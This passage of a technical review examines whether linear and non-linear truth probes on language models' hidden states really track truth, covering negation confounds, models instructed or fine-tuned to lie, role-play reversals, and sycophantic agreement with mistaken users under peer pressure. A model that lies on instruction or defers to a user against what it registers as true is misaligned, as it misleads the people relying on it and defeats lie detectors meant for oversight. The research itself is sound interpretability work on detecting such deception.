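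Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth that accompanies it in the training statements but not in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that this feature could be close association between the things a statement mentions. Paris and France are closely associated whether the statement is "Paris is in France", which is true, or "Paris is not in France", which is false.

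A small model shows how this reverses a probe. Suppose that the hidden state holds truth and association along two perpendicular directions, u and v, each of length one:

x = t · a · u + c · b · v

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, c is +1 if the two things are associated and −1 if not, and a and b are the strengths of the two signals. In affirmative statements c equals t, and in negated ones c equals −t. A probe that points from the average false affirmative statement to the average true one has the direction a·u + b·v. The gap between its scores for true and false statements is then proportional to

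affirmative statements: a² + b²

negated statements: a² − b²

If b is twice a, the gap is 5a² for affirmative statements and −3a² for negated ones. The probe therefore ranks false negated statements above true ones, although the truth signal is as strong as it is for affirmative statements.

Accuracy below chance doesn't show whether a probe reads truth or a feature correlated with truth in the training data. If a probe reads a single yes-or-no feature and both classes are balanced, its accuracy is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the feature and the truth. A correlation of 0.8 in the training data gives 90% accuracy, and a correlation of −0.8 in the test data gives 10%. A probe that correctly reads what the model represents as true would also score 10% if the model had switched to the wrong answer on 90% of the questions.

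Marks and Tegmark found this kind of reversal in a probe trained without truth labels to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. The probe was accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.95. The correlation was −0.89 for negated translations and −0.63 for negated statements about cities, because the model rates "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". The probe did worse than chance on datasets with such negative correlations.

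### How the reversal changes with depth

The balance between the two signals shifts from layer to layer. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated in opposite directions depending on whether the statement was negated. The two directions were at right angles further on, and lined up in later layers. In the small model above, this corresponds to b being much larger than a, then equal to it, then much smaller.

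In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the same change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which several of the pressure studies also used. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it scored the false statement higher in almost every true-false pair. By the middle layers, it generalised well to the negated statements.

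To explain the change, they compared two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had proposed in *Truth is Universal*. One indicates truth whether or not the statement contains "not", and the other changes sign with negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple recipe for finding both, which needs each fact in four forms: affirmative or negated, true or false. Subtracting the average false state from the average true one gives a direction t_A for affirmative statements and t_N for negated ones, and then

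general direction ∝ t_A + t_N

negation-sensitive direction ∝ t_A − t_N

In the notation above, the sum leaves only u and the difference leaves only v. Poulis and colleagues report that at layer 7 the negation-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more.

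Negation therefore reverses probes on this model in the early layers, whereas Kumarappan and Mujoo's lowest scores under peer pressure come from the final layer, so the same confound is unlikely to explain both. But negation may reverse probes in the late layers of other models, as Levinstein and Herrmann found in the last nine of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers.

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were small neural networks, so a non-linear probe like the one Joswin and colleagues used can learn a misleading feature just as a linear probe can.

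Training on both affirmative and negated statements should cancel the misleading feature, and Marks and Tegmark found that it improved generalisation. But when Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to their training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. Few of the other roughly 16,000 training statements were negated, so association still predicted truth very well during training.

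### Instructions to lie

Instead of negating a statement, experimenters can leave it unchanged and tell the model to answer falsely. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat easy true-or-false statements, with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) that told it either to be honest or to lie. They also wrote the start of its reply, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next word would be "True" or "False". The model could answer more than 95% of the statements correctly with honest prompts, but often fewer than 5% with the best lying prompts.

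The researchers trained a truth probe on each attention head's output at the last position, using either honest or lying prompts, and tested it on the other kind. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred well, with accuracy reaching 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, many transferred very badly, with accuracy as low as 10%. The directions of the probes trained on honest and lying prompts were also similar at first and later became *anti-parallel* (pointing in opposite directions).

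These are the extremes among thousands of individual attention heads, not averages or measurements of the residual stream. The anti-parallel directions are more informative because they suggest that a probe trained on the lying prompts learns the same distinction between true and false statements, but with the labels swapped.

Campbell and colleagues propose that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates this estimate around layers 19 to 23, the same layers they identified in patching experiments. If so, a score far below chance is a sign that the model has used the right answer. As in the tests for feigned impairment, the prompt doesn't give the wrong answer, so the model needs some information about what is true to be consistently wrong.

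As with the medical hints, the transfer results also fit a simpler explanation. The probes may have learned to detect the word the model is about to output. The model answers "True" to true statements in honest runs and to false statements in lying runs, so such a probe would reverse even if the model's estimate of the truth stayed unchanged elsewhere in the hidden state.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the answer the instruction called for. Accuracy was high under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions, peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Because there were only two possible answers, a probe that can predict the required false answer can also identify the true one, so the deceptive instruction had not removed information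 about the true answer from the hidden states.

The researchers also suggest that the model lies by changing which word it selects late in its computation. They base this on a single boundary that works under all three instructions, but their methods section describes a separate probe for each instruction. In Llama, the features they extracted also shifted most sharply between honest and deceptive prompts at layers 10 to 15, which doesn't suggest an especially late change.

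### Opposite day and role play

A conversation can reverse a probe more selectively. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and read the hidden state at that last word. The probe had to tell the factual answer from the non-factual one. They summarised the result as a *margin*:

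margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

where φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions q. A positive margin means that the probe favours the factual answers overall, and a negative one that it favours the others. Because the margin is a sum, one question can outweigh many. Nine questions at +1 and one at −12 give −3, although the probe is right on nine of the ten.

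In the first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and told the model to reverse its answers. Two examples followed. In one, the model agreed that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin on other science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. The model answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly without this conversation and 11.8% with it. A smaller test with Qwen3 14B gave a similar reversal.

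Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe was tracking the answer the model should give, which in ordinary use happens to be the factual one. They retrained it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that only a feature that did not reverse on opposite day would be useful. They then inserted longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

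The new probe still favoured the factual answers to general science questions. On questions about the topic of the conversation, its margin became negative. The model's answers followed the same pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% correct | 36.4% | – |
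| Chakras | 77.8% correct | – | 0% |

This case is less pure than opposite day because nobody tells the model to answer the test questions wrongly. But the model's own earlier turns contain claims on the same topic, and those claims could act much like an asserted answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo found some of their strongest effects when they put the peer responses into the model's own earlier turns.

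False content alone seems to have much less effect. The margin hardly changed after the model had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The researchers attribute the changes to role play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that their truth probes were sensitive to context more broadly, often reacting even to preceding sentences that should have had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

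### Reversal by a formatting instruction

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, reversed truth probes with no lie or role at all. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B received a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The researchers then supplied either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. Eight of the nine earlier probes in their comparison had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rank the wrong answer as the more truthful one. The ninth scored 0.96 on this test but 0.00 on another.

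In the training data for such probes, the true answer is usually also the one that complies with the instructions, so a probe can learn compliance instead of truth. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues added yes-or-no questions with system prompts that required the wrong answer. On the bracket test, which distinguishes truth from compliance, a similar probe trained without these questions had scored 0.11, and the new one scored 1.00. The perfect score is expected, because they designed the training data to separate the two.

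The new probe also outperformed the earlier one on a harder test, scoring 0.98 against 0.89. In this test, the model was asked to play characters such as a flat-earther, and both its usual factual answer and the character's false answer were placed after the same role-play instruction. But passing the known tests doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks truth. On Gemma 4, a probe based on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones, yet scored only 0.17 on the role-play test.

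A probe for answer letters has the same problem. On the clean Kant question, D is the correct answer, the most likely one and the one that best fits the prompt. When three peers argue for A, these properties may no longer belong to the same letter, and a probe trained only on clean prompts could be tracking any of them.

### Early-layer probes on late layers

A probe can reverse even when the prompt stays the same. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered "entailment" (that the sentence follows) and recognised none of the 4,957 contradictions in a set of 16,384 items.

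The researchers trained probes on the first fifth of the layers to predict whether the model would answer correctly. In those layers, the probes' error rate was 0.75% for Llama and 3.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. When the researchers applied the same probes to the last two fifths of the layers, the error rates rose to 86.1% and 86.3%, respectively.

Yuan and Vlachos describe this as anti-correlation, but caution that the signal need not have changed sign. Late hidden states may differ so much from early ones that the probe's boundary no longer applies to them, a problem known as *covariate shift*. Alternatively, late layers may compress hidden states into groups by the label the model is about to output, which would place contradictions it misclassifies as entailments among the genuine entailments.

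Neither alternative, in its simplest form, explains an error rate of 86%. If compression moved only the failed contradictions, the probe would misclassify only those. If a shift moved all the states to the same side of the boundary, the probe would give every item the same label. Llama answered between 53 and 70% of the items correctly, depending on the size of the set, so a constant label would be wrong on 30 to 70% of them. To reach 86%, the probe must misclassify most successes as well as most failures, unless failures were much more common in the data used for the probes.

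The paper also reports an error of 83.4% for a non-linear probe and concludes that the signal is not present in a non-linear form. An appendix states that the researchers trained this probe on the late layers. That is hard to believe, because training would have swapped the probe's two outputs and reached 83% accuracy. If they trained it on early layers instead, its high error doesn't show what a probe trained on late layers could recover.

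The main studies of pressure avoid this problem because they train a separate probe for every layer. But a probe can still be wrong far more often than chance on hidden states unlike those in its training data, even when the prompt contains no competing answer.

### Telling a named target from other causes

With two possible answers, every reversal leads to the same wrong answer. With four, the causes predict different errors, and they also differ in what should happen if an unrelated question follows in the same conversation:

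| Cause | Wrong letters the probe should give | Unrelated question in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The named answer replaces the correct one | Mostly the target | Stays correct |
| An instruction to answer wrongly | Any wrong option | Reverses too |
| Role play | Options that suit the role | Stays correct |
| A shift of all hidden states | The same letter for most questions | Probably that letter again |

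A change of sign would produce a different pattern. A four-way probe chooses the letter with the highest score, so if pressure reversed the hidden state along all the probe's directions, the probe would choose the letter that scored lowest on the clean prompt (ignoring the probe's constants). That letter would be the target on only about a third of the questions if the researchers had drawn the target at random.

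One result counts against a general reversal. When Kumarappan and Mujoo placed peer responses in the model's own earlier turns and all of them argued for the correct answer, the model didn't switch to the target answer on any question. This prompt format alone evidently doesn't reverse the readout.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's yield compares only two of the four centroids, so it can't distinguish a state that has moved toward the named target from one that has only changed sign. If the centroids are evenly spread around their common centre, a state that has flipped to the opposite side is closer to all three wrong answers than to the correct one. Yield would then be 100% for any target, so drawing new targets, as they did, would not reveal the problem.

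A more direct test would run the Kant question three times, with peers arguing for A, then B, then C, and record the probe's answer each time. The probe's answer should change from A to B to C if the peers' answer replaces the correct one, but it should be the same wrong letter all three times if the readout has merely reversed.

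## Whether the correct answer can still be decoded

Joswin and colleagues trained their linear and non-linear probes only on clean prompts, so the probes' failure doesn't justify their conclusion that the physician's hint had erased the correct answer. The hint may have moved the answer into a format that neither probe was trained to decode.

### What clean-trained probes miss

A four-way linear probe compares four scores, so only three independent directions in a 4,096-dimensional hidden state affect its output. The remaining 4,093 dimensions could contain the correct answer without changing the probe's output.

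A non-linear probe can draw on more of the state, but it still learns only from patterns in its training data. Imagine a hidden state with just two slots, each of which can hold a letter or be empty:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | D (correct) | empty |
| Pressured prompt | A (target) | D (correct) |

Slot 2 is empty on every clean prompt, so training on clean prompts doesn't teach the probe to use it. The probe will probably keep reading slot 1 on pressured prompts and output A, however flexible it is. A probe trained on pressured prompts would learn to read slot 2 and output D every time.

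*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a similar case in a small artificial network. Training the network's other outputs was enough to weaken one output, but stronger probes still recovered some of the information behind it. The study does not establish that large language models behave the same way.

One of Joswin and colleagues' own examples also fits poorly with a complete loss of knowledge. They asked Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step about a diabetic patient, with and without a physician's hint. In both runs the model correctly derived a low pH, low bicarbonate and raised ammonium and potassium, but with the hint it then chose an option that contradicted those values. This is a single case, and a model that writes out its reasoning can attend to the question again at every step, so the example doesn't show that the right letter was present at the last position when the model had to answer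 immediately.

### The experiment that would test erasure

Testing whether the correct answer has been erased requires a retrained probe. Researchers would take the questions on which the physician's hint flipped the model's answer and record the hidden states on the pressured prompts. They would then train a new probe to predict the correct letter on some of these questions and score it on the others. Each question should appear on only one side of this split, even if several speakers flipped the model's answer to it, because the probe could otherwise memorise the correct letter.

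The score to beat is 33%, not 25%, because a retrained probe can gain simply by avoiding the asserted letter.

The test can refute erasure but can't prove it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use a standard inequality that explains why:

I(V; f(H)) ≤ I(V; H)

Here V is the correct answer, H is the hidden state, f(H) is the probe's output, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The hidden state contains at least as much information about the answer as the probe extracts, and possibly far more. Accuracy well above 33% would show that the hidden state still contains the answer. Accuracy of 33% could mean that the answer was erased, that the probe is unsuitable, or that it had too little training data. Too little data is a real concern because a linear probe has 4,096 inputs and the resident's hints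 flipped the model's answer on only 291 questions.

No published study of social pressure seems to have run this experiment on the full hidden state. Chen and colleagues trained probes on pressured runs of flipped questions, but used only the outputs of individual attention heads. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes on sycophantic and non-sycophantic hidden states from Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probes reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 when tested on the same kind of sycophancy they were trained on, factual or opinion-based. They detect whether the model is giving in to the user, not which answer is correct.

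The closest match is Jayabahu's secret-bit game, in which probes trained only on truthful trials could reverse their predictions on lies. Probes trained on both truthful and lying trials reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer in all ten set-ups of the main comparison, which included models trained to lie and models only instructed to lie.

In four of the models trained to lie, the directions of these probes had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 with those of the old probes. The similarity would have been −1 if the new probes were just the old ones with the sign reversed. A linear probe also couldn't succeed by combining the expected answer with the listener's role, because "reverse the answer if the listener is a rival" is not a linear rule.

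In Jayabahu's game, the prompt contains the bit, so the probe may be decoding a copy of the input. An exam question does not contain its answer in this form, so the result doesn't show that medical answers can still be decoded after a physician's hint. The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples.

### Right answers behind wrong outputs

Other studies have looked for the correct answer in errors made without social pressure. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested whether models can look up a pairing in the prompt. The researchers paired eight nouns with eight action words in each prompt, added 64 random tokens, and asked for the action word paired with one of the nouns. They drew new pairs each time, so the nouns alone gave no clue to the answer.

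They ran 16 open models three times each and split each run's 600 prompts into three equal parts. They trained a probe for every layer on one part, used another to select the best layer, and reported accuracy only on the third. Selecting the layer on the test prompts would have inflated the reported accuracy, because some layer will always do well by luck.

Fourteen models made enough errors for a reliable estimate. When they answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy averaged about 32%, which is 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% baseline (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6 points). The highest figure was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. If the probe's output was random among the eight words whenever it could not decode the answer, it decoded the right one on about 22% of the errors. This is clear evidence that the right answer can still be decoded on some errors, but the probe failed to decode it on most of them.

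*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses the same measure and adds that a successful probe doesn't show that the model's output scores lack the information. On the pressured Kant question, D might have the second-highest output score. A retrained probe should therefore also have to beat the model's second choice.

Karim and colleagues used prompts that set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", before asking for KEY1. To make the wrong answer more prominent, they repeated the competing word 12 times in the filler text. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of the prompts correctly. When it gave a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a final-layer probe identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 2%. The researchers trained the probe on half of the 800 prompts and tested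 it on the other half.

With 512 filler tokens the model got every prompt wrong, so the probe was trained only on failures, as it would be in the missing experiment on flips. It still reached 39.0%.

However, 2% is a lenient baseline. The prompt assigns only two words, so a probe that detected both and chose between them at random would score 50%. The 73.9% accuracy is well above that, but the 39.0% accuracy is below it. The 39.0% result shows that some information about the right word remained in the hidden state, but not that the state still linked that word to KEY1.

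In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct answer. The model solved half of the 800 problems. In the late layers, three of the four types of probe were more than 90% accurate on held-out problems. Even if these probes were right on every problem the model solved, they must have been right on more than 80% of those it got wrong.

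The fourth type of probe, which predicted the digit as a single number on a linear scale, performed poorly at every layer. It had the same training data as the others, so even a retrained probe can miss an answer that is present.

These errors differ from a flip in where the right answer comes from and in what favours the wrong one:

| Type of error | Source of the right answer | What favours a wrong answer |
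|---|---|---|
| Flip under social pressure | Mainly the model's knowledge | Someone asserts it |
| Lookup error (Ravulapalli and colleagues) | A pair in the prompt | Other pairs in the prompt |
| Lookup error (Karim and colleagues) | A pair in the prompt | A later word, repeated many times |
| Addition error (Sun and colleagues) | A calculation | Nothing in the prompt |

Karim and colleagues' experiment repeats a wrong answer in the prompt, which makes it the most similar of the three to social pressure, although nobody in the prompt claims that the answer is correct. The study of addition errors is the least similar. All three make it more plausible that D can still be decoded on the pressured Kant question, but none can show how often this happens. Ni and Zou did study peer pressure, but they recovered a fact underlying the answer rather than the answer itself.

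### Whether the probe works out the answer itself

A retrained probe is trained on the correct answers, so it might learn to solve the task itself from information about the question. If it did, its success would not be evidence that the model had the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, so if they were adding the numbers, they should have predicted the sum there too. They predicted it accurately only in much later layers. The test isn't conclusive, because later layers may hold the two numbers in a form that makes them easier to add. Sun and colleagues favour a middle position, that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result. That would rule out erasure, but it wouldn't show that the model had a finished answer.

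Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested whether the probe was using a simpler shortcut, such as detecting which words are in the prompt or which came last. They kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe using the shortcut would give the same word every time and score 12.5%. The actual probes scored 37 points higher on average, so their output depended on the question and not only on the list. Pythia-410M was the only model whose probe did no better than this baseline, and it was also a model whose errors contained no readable answer.

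Comparing layers provides another check, because training on the right answers produced high accuracy only after the network had processed the prompt through many layers. In Karim and colleagues' experiment with 256 filler tokens, the same training procedure gave 1.9% accuracy before the first layer, 8.3% at layer 18 and 73.9% at layer 35. When Jayabahu's models had to infer the secret bit, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16.

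The objection is weaker for the Kant question. A linear probe trained on a few hundred questions can't learn enough philosophy, history and medicine to answer new ones. It could still exploit patterns in the test, for example if correct options tended to be longer. Researchers could check by training the same kind of probe on questions that the model gets wrong even without pressure. If the probe did as well on those questions as on the flips, it would probably not be decoding an answer that the model had lost under pressure.

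### Truth in the middle layers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, applied both frozen and retrained probes to models they had trained to make errors. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each model answered correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a wrong rule if it contained "Bob". Under the wrong rule for sums, a result counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high. The wrong rules sometimes gave the correct answer, so a probe could not recover the truth just by reversing the model's output.

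A probe trained with the true labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on held-out questions at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for one trained on Alice's prompts. The correct answer was therefore almost as easy to decode when the model gave wrong answers as when it gave right ones.

The accuracy of frozen probes, trained on Alice's prompts and applied to Bob's, depended much more on the layer. In the middle layers they usually still tracked the truth, but in later layers some tracked the model's output instead. A frozen probe can thus fail in late layers where a retrained probe would succeed, and Joswin and colleagues' probes failed in late layers.

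Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer ℓ that satisfies

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

They measured both values on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. At these layers, their best probe type recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

The comparison with social pressure is imperfect because fine-tuning taught each model the right answers and the wrong rule together, which may have led it to compute both before selecting one. A model given a physician's hint has had no such training on the question.

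### The case that models notice the error

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that a model that agrees with a mistaken user has registered the mistake, but later processing overrides it. This is the opposite of the erasure view.

Pandey compared two tasks in 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one, a user states a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its contribution to the residual stream differs between wrong and right answers:

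importance = ‖average contribution for wrong answers − average contribution for right answers‖

For each task, Pandey selected the √N (rounded up) most important heads in a model with N heads. Two unrelated selections would share about one head. The actual selections shared 40 to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, they shared 13 of 15.

Setting the output of these 13 heads to zero raised the rate at which Gemma-2-2B agreed with mistaken users from 28% to 81%. The model's accuracy on true-or-false statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. Zeroing other heads with equally large output weights had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing.

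The shared heads also persisted when the behaviour changed. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, 3.5% of the time, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of 72. Pandey takes this as evidence that the newer training changed how the model acts on the signal but did not remove it.

The results vary more across models than the Gemma figures suggest. Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistaken user in the test, and silencing its shared heads *lowered* that rate by 61 percentage points. Its true-or-false accuracy was 50%, the chance level, both before and after. In the two 70B Llama models, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on agreement. Pandey attributes this to redundant pathways in one model and a very low starting rate in the other, and reports that different interventions on the same signal did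 have an effect.

The importance scores also don't directly test the claim about what happens when a model gives in, because they average over all prompts with a mistaken user, and Gemma-2-2B resisted on 72% of them. The signal could be strong on those prompts and absent when the model gave in.

Using a logit lens, Pandey found a difference between resisted and sycophantic trials in Gemma-2-2B that peaked at layer 19 and had fallen by more than half by the final layer. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer. But if the model had recognised the mistake equally well in both groups, the difference should have been small in the middle layers and grown later.

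The better evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, because it always gave in to the user. Pandey trained a probe to distinguish mistaken from correct users and applied it unchanged to true and false statements, where it reached an AUROC of 0.85. The model must therefore have encoded something about the mistake even on prompts where it agreed with the user. That could be recognition of the error, or only the weaker association between a question and a wrong answer, which has made truth probes misleading before.

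Even a clear signal that the user is wrong would be compatible with some of what Joswin and colleagues claim. On the Kant question, such a signal would rule out A but leave B, C and D, so a model could represent the user's error but no longer represent the correct answer.

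## When a probe reads format, position or confidence

Both frozen and retrained probes can learn to use any feature of the hidden state that predicts their labels. On the Kant question, that feature could be the correct answer, the prompt's layout or the model's confidence. A probe's score can therefore change, or stay high, for reasons largely unrelated to whether the model still has the answer.

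### A readout fitted at another token position

Kumarappan and Mujoo also ran their experiments without the suffix "The correct answer is (", so the last position was a template marker that opens the model's reply instead of the bracket before a letter. They first measured yield there using the centroids they had fitted with the suffix present. Yield was between 43.5% and 48.5% in all 16 conditions, whereas with the suffix it had ranged from about 10% to nearly 100%.

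At face value, this would mean that weak and strong pressure work equally well once the suffix is gone. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the result to the readout instead. Hidden states at the two positions lie in separate regions, so the new states all landed near the midpoint between the old centroids. Suppose they all land at roughly the same point p. A question then counts as switched if

distance(p, target centroid) < distance(p, correct centroid)

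which depends only on the question's two letters and not on the prompt. Each question had the same target in every condition, so every condition gives the same yield. It is close to 50% because the target's centroid is about as likely as the correct one to be the nearer of the two.

Centroids refitted at the right position gave a sensible result, with yield rising as more peers argued for the target. It was 8.25% with none of the four peers doing so, 19.75% with one, 24% with two, 36.25% with three and 68% with all four. With the suffix, yield had stayed below 13% until all four argued for the target, then jumped to 80.25%.

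To find out whether the refitted version simply had too little data, Kumarappan and Mujoo added more clean questions:

| Clean questions | Probe accuracy, layer 25 | Yield, all peers correct | Yield, all peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80.3% | 8.25% | 68.0% |
| 800 | 89.6% | 25.75% | 51.5% |
| 1,200 | 91.1% | 16.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,600 | 90.1% | 33.75% | 57.75% |
| 2,000 | 89.3% | 38.5% | 49.25% |

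The probes improved, mostly with the first 400 extra questions, while the gap between the two yields shrank from 60 points to 11. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that probes benefit from a wider range of questions, but centroids must come from questions like the test questions. But they cross-validated the probes on the enlarged set of clean questions and measured yield on the original pressured questions, so the table does not show that a probe trained on 2,000 questions reads pressured states better.

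The false positives when all peers were correct revealed the problem, so researchers should include an all-peers-correct condition whenever they move a readout to a new position.

### The letter or the answer behind it

After a model chooses an option, it still has to find that option's letter. Lieberum and colleagues identified attention heads that do this in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. These "correct letter" heads attend from the last position to the label of the correct option and copy that letter to the output. They depend on other heads, called content gatherers, which bring information from the text of the correct option to the last position.

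In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used probes to separate choosing an option from linking it to its letter. They trained four-way probes on school science questions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Then they shuffled the option letters without moving the text, so the third option might now be labelled A. Right after the last option, middle-layer probes still predicted the correct option's position in the list but not its new letter. Just before the answer, late-layer probes predicted the new letter almost perfectly but no longer predicted the position.

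The pressure studies read their frozen probes at the last position, and the lowest scores come from late layers. If the same two steps occur there, a probe that moves from D to A on the Kant question shows that the model has selected another letter. The model could still encode, at an earlier stage, that "a good will" is the right option. This is an inference, because Wong and colleagues tested only two fairly small models and applied no pressure.

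A probe on the content of the options would test this, but the pressure should come before the question, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. If it comes after the question, causal masking prevents it from affecting a probe at the end of the options. If, with the pressure first, the content probe pointed to "a good will" while the letter probe gave A, the pressure would have acted between choosing the option and choosing the letter.

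The pressured prompt also repeats the letter A, and a probe could pick up the repetition. To avoid this, the peers could argue for "right action" without naming its letter. Replacing the letters is riskier. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, labelled the options Q, Z, R and X and examined the hidden states of two models, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The hidden states sometimes favoured A, B, C or D first and switched to the given labels only in a late layer. A logit lens restricted to Q, Z, R and X would not show the earlier preference for A, B, C or D.

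Wiegreffe and colleagues also made four versions of every question, with the correct option in a different place each time, so each letter is correct equally often. On the Kant question, peers could keep arguing for the text "right action" while its letter changed between versions. If the probe's prediction moved with that text from A to B to C, rather than staying on A, the probe would be responding to the option the peers support.

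### Certainty in place of correctness

Kumarappan and Mujoo keep only questions with a clean probability above 0.8, so every training state comes from a confident and correct answer.

With balanced letters, the model's confidence does not indicate which letter is right, so confidence alone cannot raise a four-way probe's accuracy on clean prompts. But a filter that keeps only confident cases can leave the boundary between letters poorly determined. Suppose that along some direction, confident D states lie near +6 and confident A states near −6. A boundary at −2 and one at +2 both classify all the training states correctly. If pressure makes the model less confident and moves a D state to +1, the boundary at −2 still gives D, but the one at +2 gives A. The probe's answer may then change only because the training set contained no hesitant cases.

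Training the probe on questions with a wide range of clean probabilities would constrain its boundary more tightly. Including questions that the model gets wrong on clean prompts would also help, because those are the only ones where the correct letter differs from the letter the model outputs.

Confidence is a more direct shortcut for probes that predict whether an answer is right or wrong, because models are usually more accurate when they are confident. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared such probes with confidence scores taken from the output of two code-writing models. For DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUC of 0.842 and a score based on token entropy had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had a lower AUC than a confidence score, at 0.677 against 0.703. A probe that had learned only confidence could have done about as well.

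Correctness probes can detect more than confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on correctness separated right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, did not. The difference matters most for common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence, so a test set of confident errors is a good control for confidence.

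Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed a frozen correctness probe through a conversation. The probe learned to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct. A user then challenged the answer and proposed a wrong one. These are the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones before and after the challenge, on 195 questions:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
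| Frozen probe, on held-out questions | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Model's judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The model's own judgement separated right from wrong answers as well as before, so the fall in the probe's score does not mean that the model had lost this information. Tran argues that the probe follows the answer the model keeps. When the user only asked again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, yet the probe's estimated probability that they were correct rose by 0.38 on average. This increase does not just reflect likelihood, because changes in the probe's estimate were only weakly related to changes in likelihood across the answers that stayed wrong.

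Tran found that the probe's score on persistent errors rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but had fitted the probes on the same questions used to test them. On held-out questions, the score still rose for Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.32, and for Llama-3-8B. The increase did not hold up for the other four models, and for Mistral and Phi-4 the score fell. Probes trained on shuffled labels often matched the original result.

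### What the prompt alone gives away

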